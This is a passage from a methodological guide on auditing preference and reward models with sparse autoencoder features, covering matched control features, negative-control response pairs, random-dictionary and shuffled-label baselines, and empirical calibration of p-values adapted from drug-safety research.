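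2. Exclude features with a related meaning. Zhang and Wang rejected controls whose cosine with the candidate was above 0.10 in size. That catches similar directions and the opposite end of the same scale, but not a feature with a related meaning and a different direction. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, excluded by meaning instead. They grouped the features of Gemma-2-2B by concept, swapped the groups for one US state with those for another, and checked whether the model now named the other state's capital. Their random controls had the same number of features in each layer but came from outside every relevant group. The swap worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs with the labelled features, 0.7% with the random controls, and 4.2% with features chosen for high influence regardless of meaning. An auditor should never exclude a feature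 because it turned out to move the reward gap. That would guarantee controls with no effect.

3. Set a caliper for each variable. *DV-Lens* (2026), which edits columns of a model's weights, offers a strict example. It drew controls from within 5% of the original column's rank by length and discarded any comparison in which the lengths differed by more than 2.5%. The edits succeeded in 30.8% of cases and the controls in 3.1%, though with only one random draw per comparison. For SAE features, a ratio is often easier to use, such as at most 1.25 times larger or smaller.

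4. Draw several controls for each candidate, such as the five that Cho and colleagues used. If more than five qualify, the auditor can take the nearest. Zhang and Wang measured distance by adding the squared differences in the logarithms of firing count and decoder length. Decoder length is the length of vᵢ, and many SAEs fix it at 1, so the length that ablation subtracts is more useful here.

5. Check the balance over the whole set, using standardised differences and also the distributions. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared an SAE with a random dictionary that had nearly the same average number of active features, about 123 against 128. But the random dictionary's median was only 50, and 11% of its features never fired on the calibration texts. The averages alone would have hidden this.

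6. Ablate the controls exactly as the candidate, on the same response pairs and token positions, with the same kind of replacement value. The auditor should also record how much each ablation actually removed, because a control that is silent at those positions is no control.

In this invented example, a candidate fires on 60% of response tokens, and ablating it subtracts a vector with an average length of 8.0. With a ratio of 1.25, a control must fire on 48 to 75% of tokens, and its subtracted vector must have an average length of 6.4 to 10.0. The table omits the outlier overlap and the split between responses for brevity.

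| Feature | Firing rate | Length removed | Cosine with candidate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 52% | 7.1 | 0.04 | Keep |
| Q | 64% | 3.0 | 0.02 | Reject, because it removes too little |
| R | 58% | 8.4 | −0.91 | Reject, because it is the other end of the same scale |
| S | 9% | 7.8 | 0.01 | Reject, because it fires too rarely |

The auditor still needs to check what feature P responds to. If it tracks distance from the start of the text, it could easily influence the reward, which would put the no-effect condition in doubt. Most features that resemble an always-active candidate will raise similar doubts. An auditor who finds only one or two eligible controls should also use the constructed direction v′ and report that the dictionary has few features like the candidate, rather than widen the caliper until five appear.

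## Which response pairs, outputs and models should show no effect?

When the dictionary has few features like the candidate, an auditor can keep the candidate and change the measurement. The candidate should contribute nothing to the reward gap on some response pairs, and removing it should not change some outputs. The whole analysis should also give a null result when run on certain altered models and datasets. The controls below are proposals, except where a named study ran them.

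### Pairs that do not differ in the concept

Suppose an auditor believes that a feature tracks admissions of uncertainty and that the preference model penalises them. Removing the feature should then change the reward gap between two responses when only one admits uncertainty, but change it little when both do so equally or neither does.

How informative each type of control pair is depends on how often the feature fires. A sparse feature doesn't fire when neither response admits uncertainty, so the result is zero whatever the feature means, and the useful test is pairs in which both responses admit uncertainty. An always-active feature fires on most tokens of every response, so pairs in which neither response admits uncertainty are a demanding test of its label.

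The auditor also has to decide which response to subtract from which. In the main pairs, the auditor subtracts the other response from the one that admits uncertainty. The control pairs have no such order, and if the auditor orders them at random, positive and negative effects cancel and the average is zero even for a badly mislabelled feature. Ordering the control pairs by a suspected distortion, such as length, is better.

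In an invented example, the feature's share of the reward gap between responses A and B averages −0.8 points when only A admits uncertainty. In control pairs where neither response admits uncertainty, its share averages 0.0 when the responses are labeled A and B at random, but −0.6 when the shorter one is labeled A. If responses that admit uncertainty also tend to be shorter, length could account for much of the −0.8.

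### Rewriting a response twice

Pairs that differ in exactly one respect are rare in preference datasets, so researchers usually ask a language model to change one feature of a response and nothing else. These models do not fully follow the instruction. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever feature it was asked to change.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting every response twice. (Reber and colleagues published the work at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.) Let Re(y, 1) be response y after a rewrite that gives it some attribute, and Re(y, 0) the same response after a rewrite that takes the attribute away. For a response that has the attribute, the obvious comparison is

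single rewrite: r(y) − r(Re(y, 0))

RATE instead compares two texts that both came out of the rewriter:

double rewrite: r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))

For a response that lacks the attribute, the double comparison is r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)). The average of this difference over a dataset estimates the attribute's effect on the reward.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that should have no effect. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel, and scored the reviews with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3. One review with typos scored −7.6. Its first rewrite started with a consonant and its second started with a vowel again. Neither rewrite had typos, and both scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite and gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel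 lowered the score. The RATE estimate compares the two rewrites and gives 0. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the typos increased, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

The errors cancel if the rewriter's incidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions and their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the attribute. If a rewriter adds headings whenever it lengthens an answer and drops them whenever it shortens one, RATE will include the headings' effect on the reward in its estimate for length.

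The attribute must also make sense for the text. One answer in the HH-RLHF dataset calls bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup but is labeled "not positive" for sentiment. The first rewrite called the soup wonderful, and the second called it disappointing. ArmoRM gave the original a reward of 0.100, the first rewrite 0.102 and the second 0.051. RATE therefore estimates an effect of 0.052, while a single rewrite gives 0.002, because the second rewrite did not come close to restoring the original. Reber and colleagues give similar examples and advise reading the rewrites.

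On existing reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger effects of sentiment, than a plain comparison of responses with and without each attribute. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the "length bias" in earlier reports may come from how researchers measured it.

RATE measures how an attribute affects the whole reward, but an auditor can adapt it to a single feature. The auditor replaces each reward r with the feature's effect on it, which is the score with the feature minus the score without it. The auditor then tests the claim with rewrites that add or remove admissions of uncertainty, and uses rewrites that change the first letter as a control. RATE's assumptions now apply to the feature's effect, so the auditor should check them again.

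### Length, formatting and paraphrase

Pairs that differ only in length or formatting often have reward gaps far from zero, so they can't be assumed to work as negative controls. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE to make pairs that differ mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Preference models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time, where 50% would mean indifference. The modest figure for length fits Reber and colleagues' suspicion that earlier estimates were too high.

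The prediction of no effect therefore applies to the candidate feature's share of the reward gap. If a feature supposedly tracks honesty, removing it should not change how much the model prefers a list to the same content in prose. This holds whether or not people also prefer lists. They mostly did, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness.

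The pairs that differ in vagueness would make poor controls for an honesty feature, because a vaguer answer also contains less information. An auditor should use the changes that alter the content least.

Paraphrases extend the idea to changes of wording in general. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the chosen response to neutralise its formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases, and leaves the rejected response alone. It then computes

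m = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

m′ = r(rewritten chosen) − r(rejected)

change = |m − m′|, with a flip if m′ < 0

The change in the reward gap is the difference between the scores of the two versions of the chosen response. The rejected response cancels out and affects only whether the preference flips. The comparison also uses a single rewrite, so a rewriter that tidies up every text will make the model look sensitive to style.

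*DynaCF* sets a pair's sensitivity to zero if it has no valid rewrite. That may be convenient for training a reward model, but an auditor should record such a pair as missing. Otherwise, the pairs that are hardest to rewrite will count as evidence that the candidate passed.

*RewardExplainer* tests each explanation by editing both responses in a pair. If the explanation is that the model rewards concrete examples, adding examples to the lower-scoring response should raise its reward, and removing them from the higher-scoring response should lower its reward. With FsfairX as the target, 36% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, compared with 48% for the best explainer trained on the results of such tests.

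If any change in the right direction counts as a pass, edits that move rewards up or down at random would pass both tests about a quarter of the time, so the 36% is less impressive than it looks. Requiring both directions still gives some protection against a rewriter that improves everything, because it would raise the higher-scoring response's reward when that reward should fall.

### Small gaps, and the trouble with large ones

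Smith and Brinkmann studied only the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps in their dataset. Large gaps offer more to explain, but the gap is the outcome under study, and selecting pairs by their outcome can make a feature look important when it has no consistent effect.

Suppose a reward gap is the sum of three independent influences, one of them a feature that tracks length. Each is equally likely to add +1 or −1 in favour of the response that people chose, so each averages zero over all pairs. Of the eight equally likely combinations, one gives a gap of 3 and three give a gap of 1. Across these four positive gaps, each influence is +1 in three and −1 in one, so it averages +0.5. If the auditor keeps only gaps of 3, the average is +1. An auditor who looked only at pairs selected in either way would wrongly report that the length feature generally favours chosen responses.

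The selection also creates associations between independent causes. When length counts against the chosen response, correctness must count in its favour for the gap to be positive. Among the four combinations with a positive gap, three have length in the chosen response's favour, and correctness also favours it in only two of those. Length and correctness therefore seem to trade off after selection, though they were independent in the full dataset.

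Memorisation is another reason to be careful. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models and new to the other five. They measured memorisation as

P(correct, pair in training data) − P(correct, pair held out)

The models memorised mainly the easy pairs, on which people had expressed a strong preference. A strong preference predicted a confident, correct answer for pairs in the training data but was a weak predictor for pairs the models had not seen. In one of the two datasets, PRISM, the training objective used the strength of people's preferences, which may explain part of this. Strength was still a dominant predictor in the other dataset, where the objective did not use it.

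If a model gives the chosen response a probability of 60% when the pair is new and 95% after training on it, the reward gap grows from 0.4 to 2.9 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Many of the largest gaps in a model's training data may therefore come from pairs it has partly memorised, and the features behind those gaps may be a poor guide to how it scores new answers. Smith and Brinkmann took their pairs from the dataset their preference model was trained on.

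Verhoeven and colleagues also found that in PRISM, which contains answers from 21 chatbots, the strongest predictor was which chatbots wrote the two responses. An auditor can remove that difference by using pairs in which the same chatbot wrote both responses.

A better sample covers the whole range of gaps and uses only pairs that were not in the model's training data. An auditor who wants extra pairs with large gaps can include them, then weight the pairs so that each range of gaps counts according to its true share of the data.

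Pairs with small gaps belong in the sample, but a small gap does not mean that each feature contributes nothing, because one feature may add 2 points while another takes 2 away. These pairs are more useful for comparison with large-gap pairs. If the candidate's share averages 0.9 in size when the gap is below 0.5 and 1.0 when the gap is above 5 (invented numbers), the feature has a real or apparent effect in both groups but does not explain why some gaps are large.

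### Positions and outputs that should not change

A preference model outputs only one number per response, so few other outputs can serve as controls. An auditor can instead use position in the text, by ablating the feature only on the tokens before an admission of uncertainty. Activations never depend on later tokens, so the feature's activity there cannot be a response to the admission. If the reward gap changes about as much as when the feature is ablated on every token, the feature's label doesn't explain the effect.

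Tokens after the admission are less suitable because they can carry information about it. Earlier tokens can also hint at the admission, as in an opening like "That's a hard question", so the auditor should read the earlier text or start with responses that give no such hint.

Some reward models score several qualities separately, such as helpfulness and verbosity, before combining them. The verbosity score could serve as a control output for a feature that supposedly tracks correctness. If altering the feature also changes the verbosity score, that would suggest either general damage to the model or a hidden link between the feature and length.

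A control can also measure the same output on unrelated responses. In SARM, the preference model with a built-in SAE, Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most associated with safety and multiplied its weight in the reward head by a constant. Rewards rose for the preferred answers to safety questions, and the distribution of rewards for all other responses hardly changed.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the feature is probably inactive on many of the other responses, where changing it could not have had any effect. The rejected answers to safety questions are more interesting. If the feature were active on those too, the change would raise the scores of both the chosen and rejected answers and might leave the gap between them the same. But Zhang and colleagues pooled these rejected answers with all answers to the other questions, so an effect on this small group would be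 hard to see.

A language model has many more outputs to choose from. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used the RAVEL benchmark, which edits features to change one fact and checks that other facts stay the same. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts don't.

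An auditor should report the effect on the main outcome and the effect on the control separately rather than averaging them. An edit that does nothing leaves every other fact intact, so its average score would be about 0.5.

### Shuffled labels, random heads and random weights

A control can also replace part of the pipeline with something that contains no information about preferences. If the analysis still produces a convincing list of features, the list is not evidence about preferences.

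The control that takes the least compute is to shuffle the labels, by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a random half of the pairs, and select features again. Liu and colleagues' SparseRM always selects 256 features, even if the labels are meaningless, but the auditor can compare the scores of the real selection with those of the shuffled one. Retraining the whole preference model on shuffled labels is a stricter control but takes much more compute. The retrained model would still produce reward gaps, and any feature that ranks high in both models probably does so because of the original language model or the attribution method.

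A random reward head is cheap as well. The auditor keeps the rest of the model and replaces the head's weights w with a random vector of the same length. For a feature in the last layer, and leaving normalisation aside, the share of the gap is

C = (w · v) × Δf

where v is the feature's direction and Δf is the difference in its activity between the two responses. With a random head, w · v averages zero and has a typical size of ‖w‖‖v‖/√d, where d is the number of entries in the activations. The typical credit then depends only on the size of the feature's contribution to the activations, and a ranking by credit becomes a ranking by size.

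As an invented example, let d be 4,096, ‖w‖ be 6.4 and ‖v‖ be 1, so the typical size of w · v for a random head is 0.1. The real head gives a credit of 2.1 to a feature with a Δf of 20, and 0.6 to a feature with a Δf of 1. A random head would typically give them 2.0 and 0.1. The larger credit is therefore close to what a random head would give, while the smaller one is six times as large as expected. The first feature may still have a real effect on this gap, since 2.1 is its exact contribution, but its high rank is not evidence that training aligned the head with it.

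Randomising all of a model's weights tests the labels that researchers attach to its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to predict where the feature was active. In many settings the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes.

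A random network still receives real text, so its features can be easy to describe if they fire on one particular word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, whereas features in the random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. When they also replaced each occurrence of a token with fresh random noise, the descriptions did little better than chance.

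An accurate label can describe the text without revealing anything the model has learned. To find out what preference training added, an auditor could run the same analysis on the language model that the preference model was trained from. A feature that fires in the same places in both models probably existed before preference training, although the preference model may have learned to use it.

### Random dictionaries

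The SAE, too, can add nothing. Korznikov and colleagues, whose study first appeared in February 2026, began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation combined about 20 directions, and some directions appeared far more often than others. The team then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, using dictionaries of the correct size.

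All four dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance, which would usually be considered a reasonable reconstruction. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The directions they found were almost all among the most frequent. If the same happens in a preference model, a rare feature that matters may be missing from the dictionary, and its effect may be credited to a common feature or left in the reconstruction error. But even the most frequent direction in this test was active only about 6% of the time, so the result does not directly cover features that fire on most tokens.

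For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that kept some parts random. In a frozen-decoder SAE, the feature directions stay random and training adjusts only which inputs make each feature fire. In a frozen-encoder SAE, what triggers each feature is largely random, but training can adjust the feature's direction. In a soft-frozen SAE, training can move each direction away from its random starting point, but must keep its cosine similarity to that point at or above 0.8. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B.

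| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | About 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL score (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

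Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures cannot certify that an SAE has found meaningful features. Their most striking comparisons use the soft-frozen version, which is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction. That leaves a lot of room for learning, since two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, though one matched the ordinary SAE at predicting concepts. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, at least one is likely to correlate with almost any concept.

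A trained SAE sometimes outperforms a random dictionary by a wide margin. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) used an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B to predict the outcomes of clinical trials, then repeated the analysis with an untrained dictionary of the same size. Given only a feature's name, a language model could find the passages that activated it for 46% of the SAE features used in the prediction, compared with 20% of the random directions. In a harder test that included weakly activating passages, the figures were 25% and 4%. The SAE's advantage was much smaller in predicting whether trials would be completed.

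SARM provides a similar comparison in a preference model. Its version with a randomly initialised encoder scored 68.4 on RewardBench 2, higher than the 66.5 scored by ArmoRM, a larger reward model without an SAE. A good benchmark score therefore cannot show that the features mean anything. An auditor needs to run the random dictionary through the same test that supports the claim. For a reward gap, that test is ablation on the same pairs.

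### The solution-completeness study

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* used several of these controls on one result. Its rewards came from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and its activations from Llama-3.1-8B, so no preference model was involved. But its design resembles that of many searches for preference features and has similar weaknesses.

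From a public collection of reasoning texts with rewards between −1 and 3, the researchers kept 1,000 with a reward of at least 2.0 as good reasoning and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 as bad reasoning. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations for these texts and tested whether the features separated the two groups.

The researchers' main measure was the silhouette, which compares each text's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. It is near 1 for tight, separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. With all features, the silhouette was 0.005. The researchers then kept only the features that separated the groups individually and used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a map, on which the silhouette was 0.79.

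Most of that jump comes from choosing features because they separate the groups and then measuring the separation on the same texts. The study reports this and also examines what the selected features might be responding to. The good texts had a median length of 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the bad ones. They were also more likely to contain a final answer in a box (99% against 69%) and to close the reasoning section properly (100% against 83%).

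The researchers used the AUC to measure how well such cues predict the group. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random good text above a random bad one, which is 0.5 by chance.

| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Length only | 0.60 |
| Length, closed reasoning section and boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Words and phrases, without digits or answer cues | 0.83 |
| All words and phrases | 0.84 |

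The classifier with all words and phrases reached 0.75 on held-out texts. It can tell the groups apart without model internals, so the separation is weak evidence that the SAE found anything about reasoning.

The study concludes that the separation is mostly solution completeness, meaning whether a text contains a finished, well-formed answer. The evidence for that explanation is weaker. The 0.70 has an uncertainty of ±0.20, and removing the answer cues from the text hardly lowered the other classifier's AUC, so something else in the wording also distinguishes the groups, possibly the topic, the difficulty of the problem or the quality of the reasoning.

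The next control was an existing SAE for the same model, trained on ordinary text without any reward information. Its silhouette was 0.012 with all features, and none of its features passed the selection threshold. When the researchers redrew the map with the 50 features that differed most between the groups, the silhouette was still only 0.02. This shows that UMAP does not produce clean groups from every set of features.

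A silhouette measures whether texts form clusters, and a classifier can often separate groups that overlap heavily, so the silhouette result does not show that the reward-blind SAE lacks the information. The study reports a classifier AUC of 0.61 for this SAE's total activity but no classifier result for its individual features. A fairer comparison would use the same classifier on both SAEs.

Besides the use of rewards, the two SAEs also differ in their training text, since one was trained on reasoning texts and the other on general text. The researchers note that they still lack a control for this, an SAE trained in the same way on reasoning texts that were not filtered by reward. If that SAE separated the groups equally well, the separation would be due to training on reasoning texts rather than to the reward filter.

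Two easier controls would also help. One is to shuffle the good and bad labels before selecting features, which would show how high the silhouette score can get from selection alone. The other is to compare only texts that have a boxed answer, a closed reasoning section and similar length. About 690 of the bad texts and 990 of the good ones have boxed answers, which may leave enough for a useful comparison.

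## How far must a feature exceed its controls to be credited?

Controls that should show no effect rarely show exactly zero. Removing almost any large feature moves the reward gap a little, and some unrelated features may move it a lot. An auditor therefore needs a rule for deciding when a candidate's effect clearly exceeds those of its controls, and the rule has to account for how many candidates the auditor tried.

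### Controls in place of zero

In an invented example, removing a candidate feature changes the reward gap by 0.90 points on average over 400 response pairs. The effects on individual pairs have a standard deviation of 2.0, so the standard error of the average is 2.0 / √400 = 0.10. An ordinary significance test divides the effect by its standard error, which gives z = 9. If the true effect were zero, a result this large would almost never occur by chance.

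But this test accounts for only one kind of error, the chance involved in sampling pairs. If removing any large feature shifts the gap by a few tenths of a point, the shift will appear in every sample, and adding pairs will only make it look more significant.

Researchers who look for drug side effects in medical records have the same problem. *Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) proposes a remedy called empirical calibration. Researchers run the same analysis on many negative controls, fit a normal distribution (the empirical null) to the results, and compare the drug's result with that distribution instead of with zero.

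For control i, let yᵢ be the measured effect and sᵢ its standard error. Let bᵢ be the control's bias, meaning the effect that the analysis would report with unlimited data. The method assumes

yᵢ ~ N(bᵢ, sᵢ²) and bᵢ ~ N(μ, σ²)

where N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Schuemie and colleagues choose the μ and σ that make the observed control results most probable. A candidate with effect y and standard error s then gets

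calibrated z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the biases, excluding sampling noise. If forty controls each have a standard error of 0.10 and their results have a standard deviation of 0.27, σ is about √(0.27² − 0.10²) = 0.25.

Suppose that those forty controls match the candidate in size and activity, and that they move the gap by 0.30 points on average. Then

calibrated z = (0.90 − 0.30) / √(0.25² + 0.10²) = 0.60 / 0.27 ≈ 2.2

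and p is about 0.03, the probability of a result this far from the controls' average if the candidate is no different from them. The candidate still stands out, but far less. It would need to move the gap by 0.83 points to reach p = 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the ordinary test. More pairs would hardly help, because σ describes how features differ and does not shrink with the sample. With unlimited pairs, z would rise only to 2.4.

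If the controls had averaged 0.01 with a spread of 0.02, the same candidate would have had a calibrated z of about 8.7. A high z is weak evidence if the controls are poorly chosen. Random directions often have almost no effect, so an auditor who used them as controls could get a z of 8.7 for a candidate that gets 2.2 against real features of similar size.

Calibration uses the effects themselves rather than their z-scores, which matters for always-active features. If such a feature shifts the gap towards the longer response by 0.05 points in nearly every pair, with a standard deviation of 0.05, its ordinary z over 400 pairs is 20. Over the same number of pairs, a feature that adds 0.3 points in 5% of them and nothing in the others has a z of only 4.6. When Schuemie and colleagues tried methods based on z-scores, estimates barely above "no effect" still came out as significant for very common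 drugs, because a large sample could make up for a bias.

### Three drug studies, recalculated

Schuemie and colleagues tested the idea by repeating three published analyses on American medical records. One linked isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, to liver injury. The other two linked sertraline, an antidepressant, to bleeding in the upper digestive tract. All three repeats agreed with the originals and had p below 0.001. The researchers then ran each analysis on drugs that, as far as anyone knows, do not cause the harm in question.

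| Study design | Drug | Controls with p < 0.05, before | Controls with p < 0.05, after | μ | σ | Drug's calibrated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort | Isoniazid | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 | −0.05 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Case–control | Sertraline | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Self-controlled | Sertraline | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

A valid test would flag about 5% of the controls. Before calibration, these tests flagged 50% and 72%. The effects are on a logarithmic scale, so a μ of 0.90 means that the average control drug in the case–control study appeared to multiply the odds of bleeding by about 2.5. Sertraline's figure was 2.2, which does not stand out from the controls.

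The cohort study had almost no bias on average, yet half its controls were falsely significant, some in the harmful direction and some in the protective one. An auditor who reported only that the control features averaged zero would miss such errors, so the spread of the control results matters as much as their mean.

Schuemie and colleagues computed the "after" column by calibrating each control against all the others. An auditor can do the same with control features before looking at the candidate. If many more than 5% of the controls still have p below 0.05 after this calibration, the normal distribution fits them badly and the candidate's calibrated p is unreliable.

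A better design can also remove much of the bias. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *A plea to stop using the case‐control design in retrospective database studies*, repeated a study that had linked the acne drug isotretinoin to ulcerative colitis. They found an odds ratio of 3.51, but almost all of the control drugs also appeared to raise the risk significantly. Comparing each patient with themselves at other times produced far less bias from the same data. For a preference model, the corresponding step might be to replace a feature with its average instead of zero, or to hold the normalisation factors fixed. The auditor should choose between these options using only the controls, so that the choice can't be made to favour the candidate.

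### The best of 300

A p-value of 0.03 is correct only if the auditor tested one feature. Smith and Brinkmann ablated a shortlist of 300. Even if none of those features had a larger effect than the controls, about eight would do as well as the candidate in the example by chance.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 300 features, 0.05 becomes 0.00017, which requires a calibrated z of about 3.8. In the example, a feature must move the gap by 1.31 points to pass, so a candidate that moves it by 0.90 fails. A candidate with a z of 8.7 would pass.

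The 0.90-point effect looks even weaker if it is the largest among 300 candidate features. If 300 independent features differed from the controls only by chance, the largest of their effects would average about 1.08 points, which is more than this candidate's.

The count of 300 may be too low, because Smith and Brinkmann's shortlist came from 32,000 features ranked by attribution patching. If the distortions that raise a feature's attribution also raise its ablation effect, the auditor has in effect searched all 32,000, and the required z is about 4.8.

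Thresholds this strict depend heavily on assuming a normal distribution. Forty controls give some information about the middle of the distribution, but almost none about how often an unrelated feature reaches four or five times the spread. An auditor who doesn't want to assume any particular distribution can rank the candidate among its controls. A candidate that exceeds all forty gets a one-sided p-value of 1/41, or 0.024, the lowest possible with forty controls. Reaching 0.00017 this way would take about 6,000 controls.

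Medical researchers already combine the two corrections. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* tested whether a record of stress predicts eight skin conditions, so its threshold was 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625. Ten of its 22 negative controls passed that threshold before calibration. After calibration, none of the controls passed, and neither did any of the eight skin conditions. The biases were typically about 6% in either direction, but even small biases can produce false positives when a study has very little sampling error. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) found in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, a study of vaccine safety, that calibration changed the results more than correcting for repeated tests did.

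### Fresh pairs, and what they cannot fix

An auditor who picks the feature with the largest effect on some response pairs should measure its effect again on other pairs. The first measurement is too high on average, because luck helped that feature rank first. The clean separation in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* came largely from skipping this step. The auditor should split the pairs by prompt, so that pairs with the same question stay together.

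Fresh pairs remove the luck of the sample but not the biases, because a feature whose removal distorts the gap in one half of the data will distort it in the other half too. Suppose the 300 worthless features are each measured with a standard error of 0.10 in each half. With μ = 0.30 and σ = 0.25, the winner averages 1.08 on the first half and still 0.97 on the second. With μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.02, it averages 0.30 on the first half and 0.02 on the second.

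Selecting a feature on some pairs and testing it on others removes most of the selection problem if the controls have a narrow spread. If the spread is wide, the auditor must still correct for all 300 features, even on fresh pairs. The auditor can instead choose the candidate without looking at effects on the reward. For example, an auditor could write down in advance the hypothesis that the model penalises admissions of uncertainty, then pick the feature whose activity best tracks such admissions, which leaves only one test to correct for.

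### When the controls have the wrong bias

Calibration assumes that the candidate's bias is drawn from the same distribution as the controls' biases. This is looser than the shared-bias condition, because no single control has to have the same bias as the candidate. Schuemie's *Method Validity*, a chapter of a handbook for research with medical records, argues that a large and varied set of controls is the better protection because nobody can know the true structure of the confounding. It recommends 50 to 100 controls. They should be reasonably independent, so two SAE features that are opposite ends of one scale should not count as two controls. Each should also have some potential for bias, so the last digit of a social security number is a bad control, and a random direction is often little better.

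Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. Mild violations made calibration too cautious, while severe ones made it produce too many false positives. Calibration also missed many more real effects. They concluded that using calibration routinely was premature and recommended reporting random and systematic error separately.

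In one of their simulations, every control had a strong bias of about the same size, while the drug of interest had very little. Calibration then subtracts the controls' bias from an estimate that has little of it. Similarly, with reward gaps, if forty controls each move the gap by 0.30 and an unbiased candidate feature truly contributes 0.30, the candidate's calibrated z is zero.

Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues replied the same year in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, calling that simulation unrealistic. They had never seen such uniform biases in real controls, and they thought that any researcher whose controls all showed a tripled risk would abandon the analysis. Real biases vary widely, so the distribution probably includes the candidate's bias, and errors will mostly be on the cautious side. They agreed that calibration reduces power. In one comparison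 of two painkillers without adjustment for differences between patients, no risk ratio between 0.6 and 2.1 could be significant at any sample size. They blamed the lack of adjustment, because calibration made little difference once they had matched the patients.

Both sides have a point, but the reply is weaker than it looks for preference models because it relies on varied controls. Random directions may all have nearly the same tiny effect, and if the candidate carries an outlier dimension, its bias could lie far outside their range. The feature could then be credited for an effect that is only bias. Leaving out one control at a time would not reveal this error, because the random directions would predict each other very well. In the 2023 paper, Schuemie and colleagues call the assumption that a candidate's bias resembles that of its controls a leap of faith, though a smaller one than assuming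 no bias at all.

Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, measured how much the choice of controls matters. They simulated studies of 50,000 people with a known treatment effect and counted how often the 95% confidence interval contained it. They used a version of calibration that adjusts the interval with the help of artificial positive controls. With an unmeasured confounder, the results were:

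| Controls | Interval contains the true effect, before | After | Average width, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same confounder, same strength | 31% | 79% | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Same confounder, varying strength | 31% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Confounder absent | 31% | 36% | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Suitable controls repaired most of the damage but made the intervals four to five times as wide. Unsuitable controls repaired almost none of it, and the narrow interval they produced would have looked reassuring. Hwang and colleagues got these figures with only five controls, and using thirty added at most six percentage points when the controls were suitable. That is encouraging for an auditor who can find only a few features like the candidate, but five controls give a very rough estimate of σ, and I doubt the simulated medical studies can settle how many a preference model needs.

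Controls can also fail by having real effects. According to the 2014 study, a few such controls should make little difference, but that depends on the size of their effects. Suppose that 36 valid controls average zero with a spread of 0.10, and four others move the gap by about 1.0. Against the valid controls alone, a candidate with an effect of 0.90 and a standard error of 0.10 has a calibrated z of 6.4. Against all 40, which have a mean of 0.10 and a spread of 0.32, its z is only 2.4. *The Fine Art of Tolerance* (Zhang, 2025) proposes fitting a mixture of two normal distributions, so that the controls with real effects need not widen the null. In simulations, this method detected real effects more often than the standard one, but it requires the auditor to assume that the larger group of controls is the valid one.

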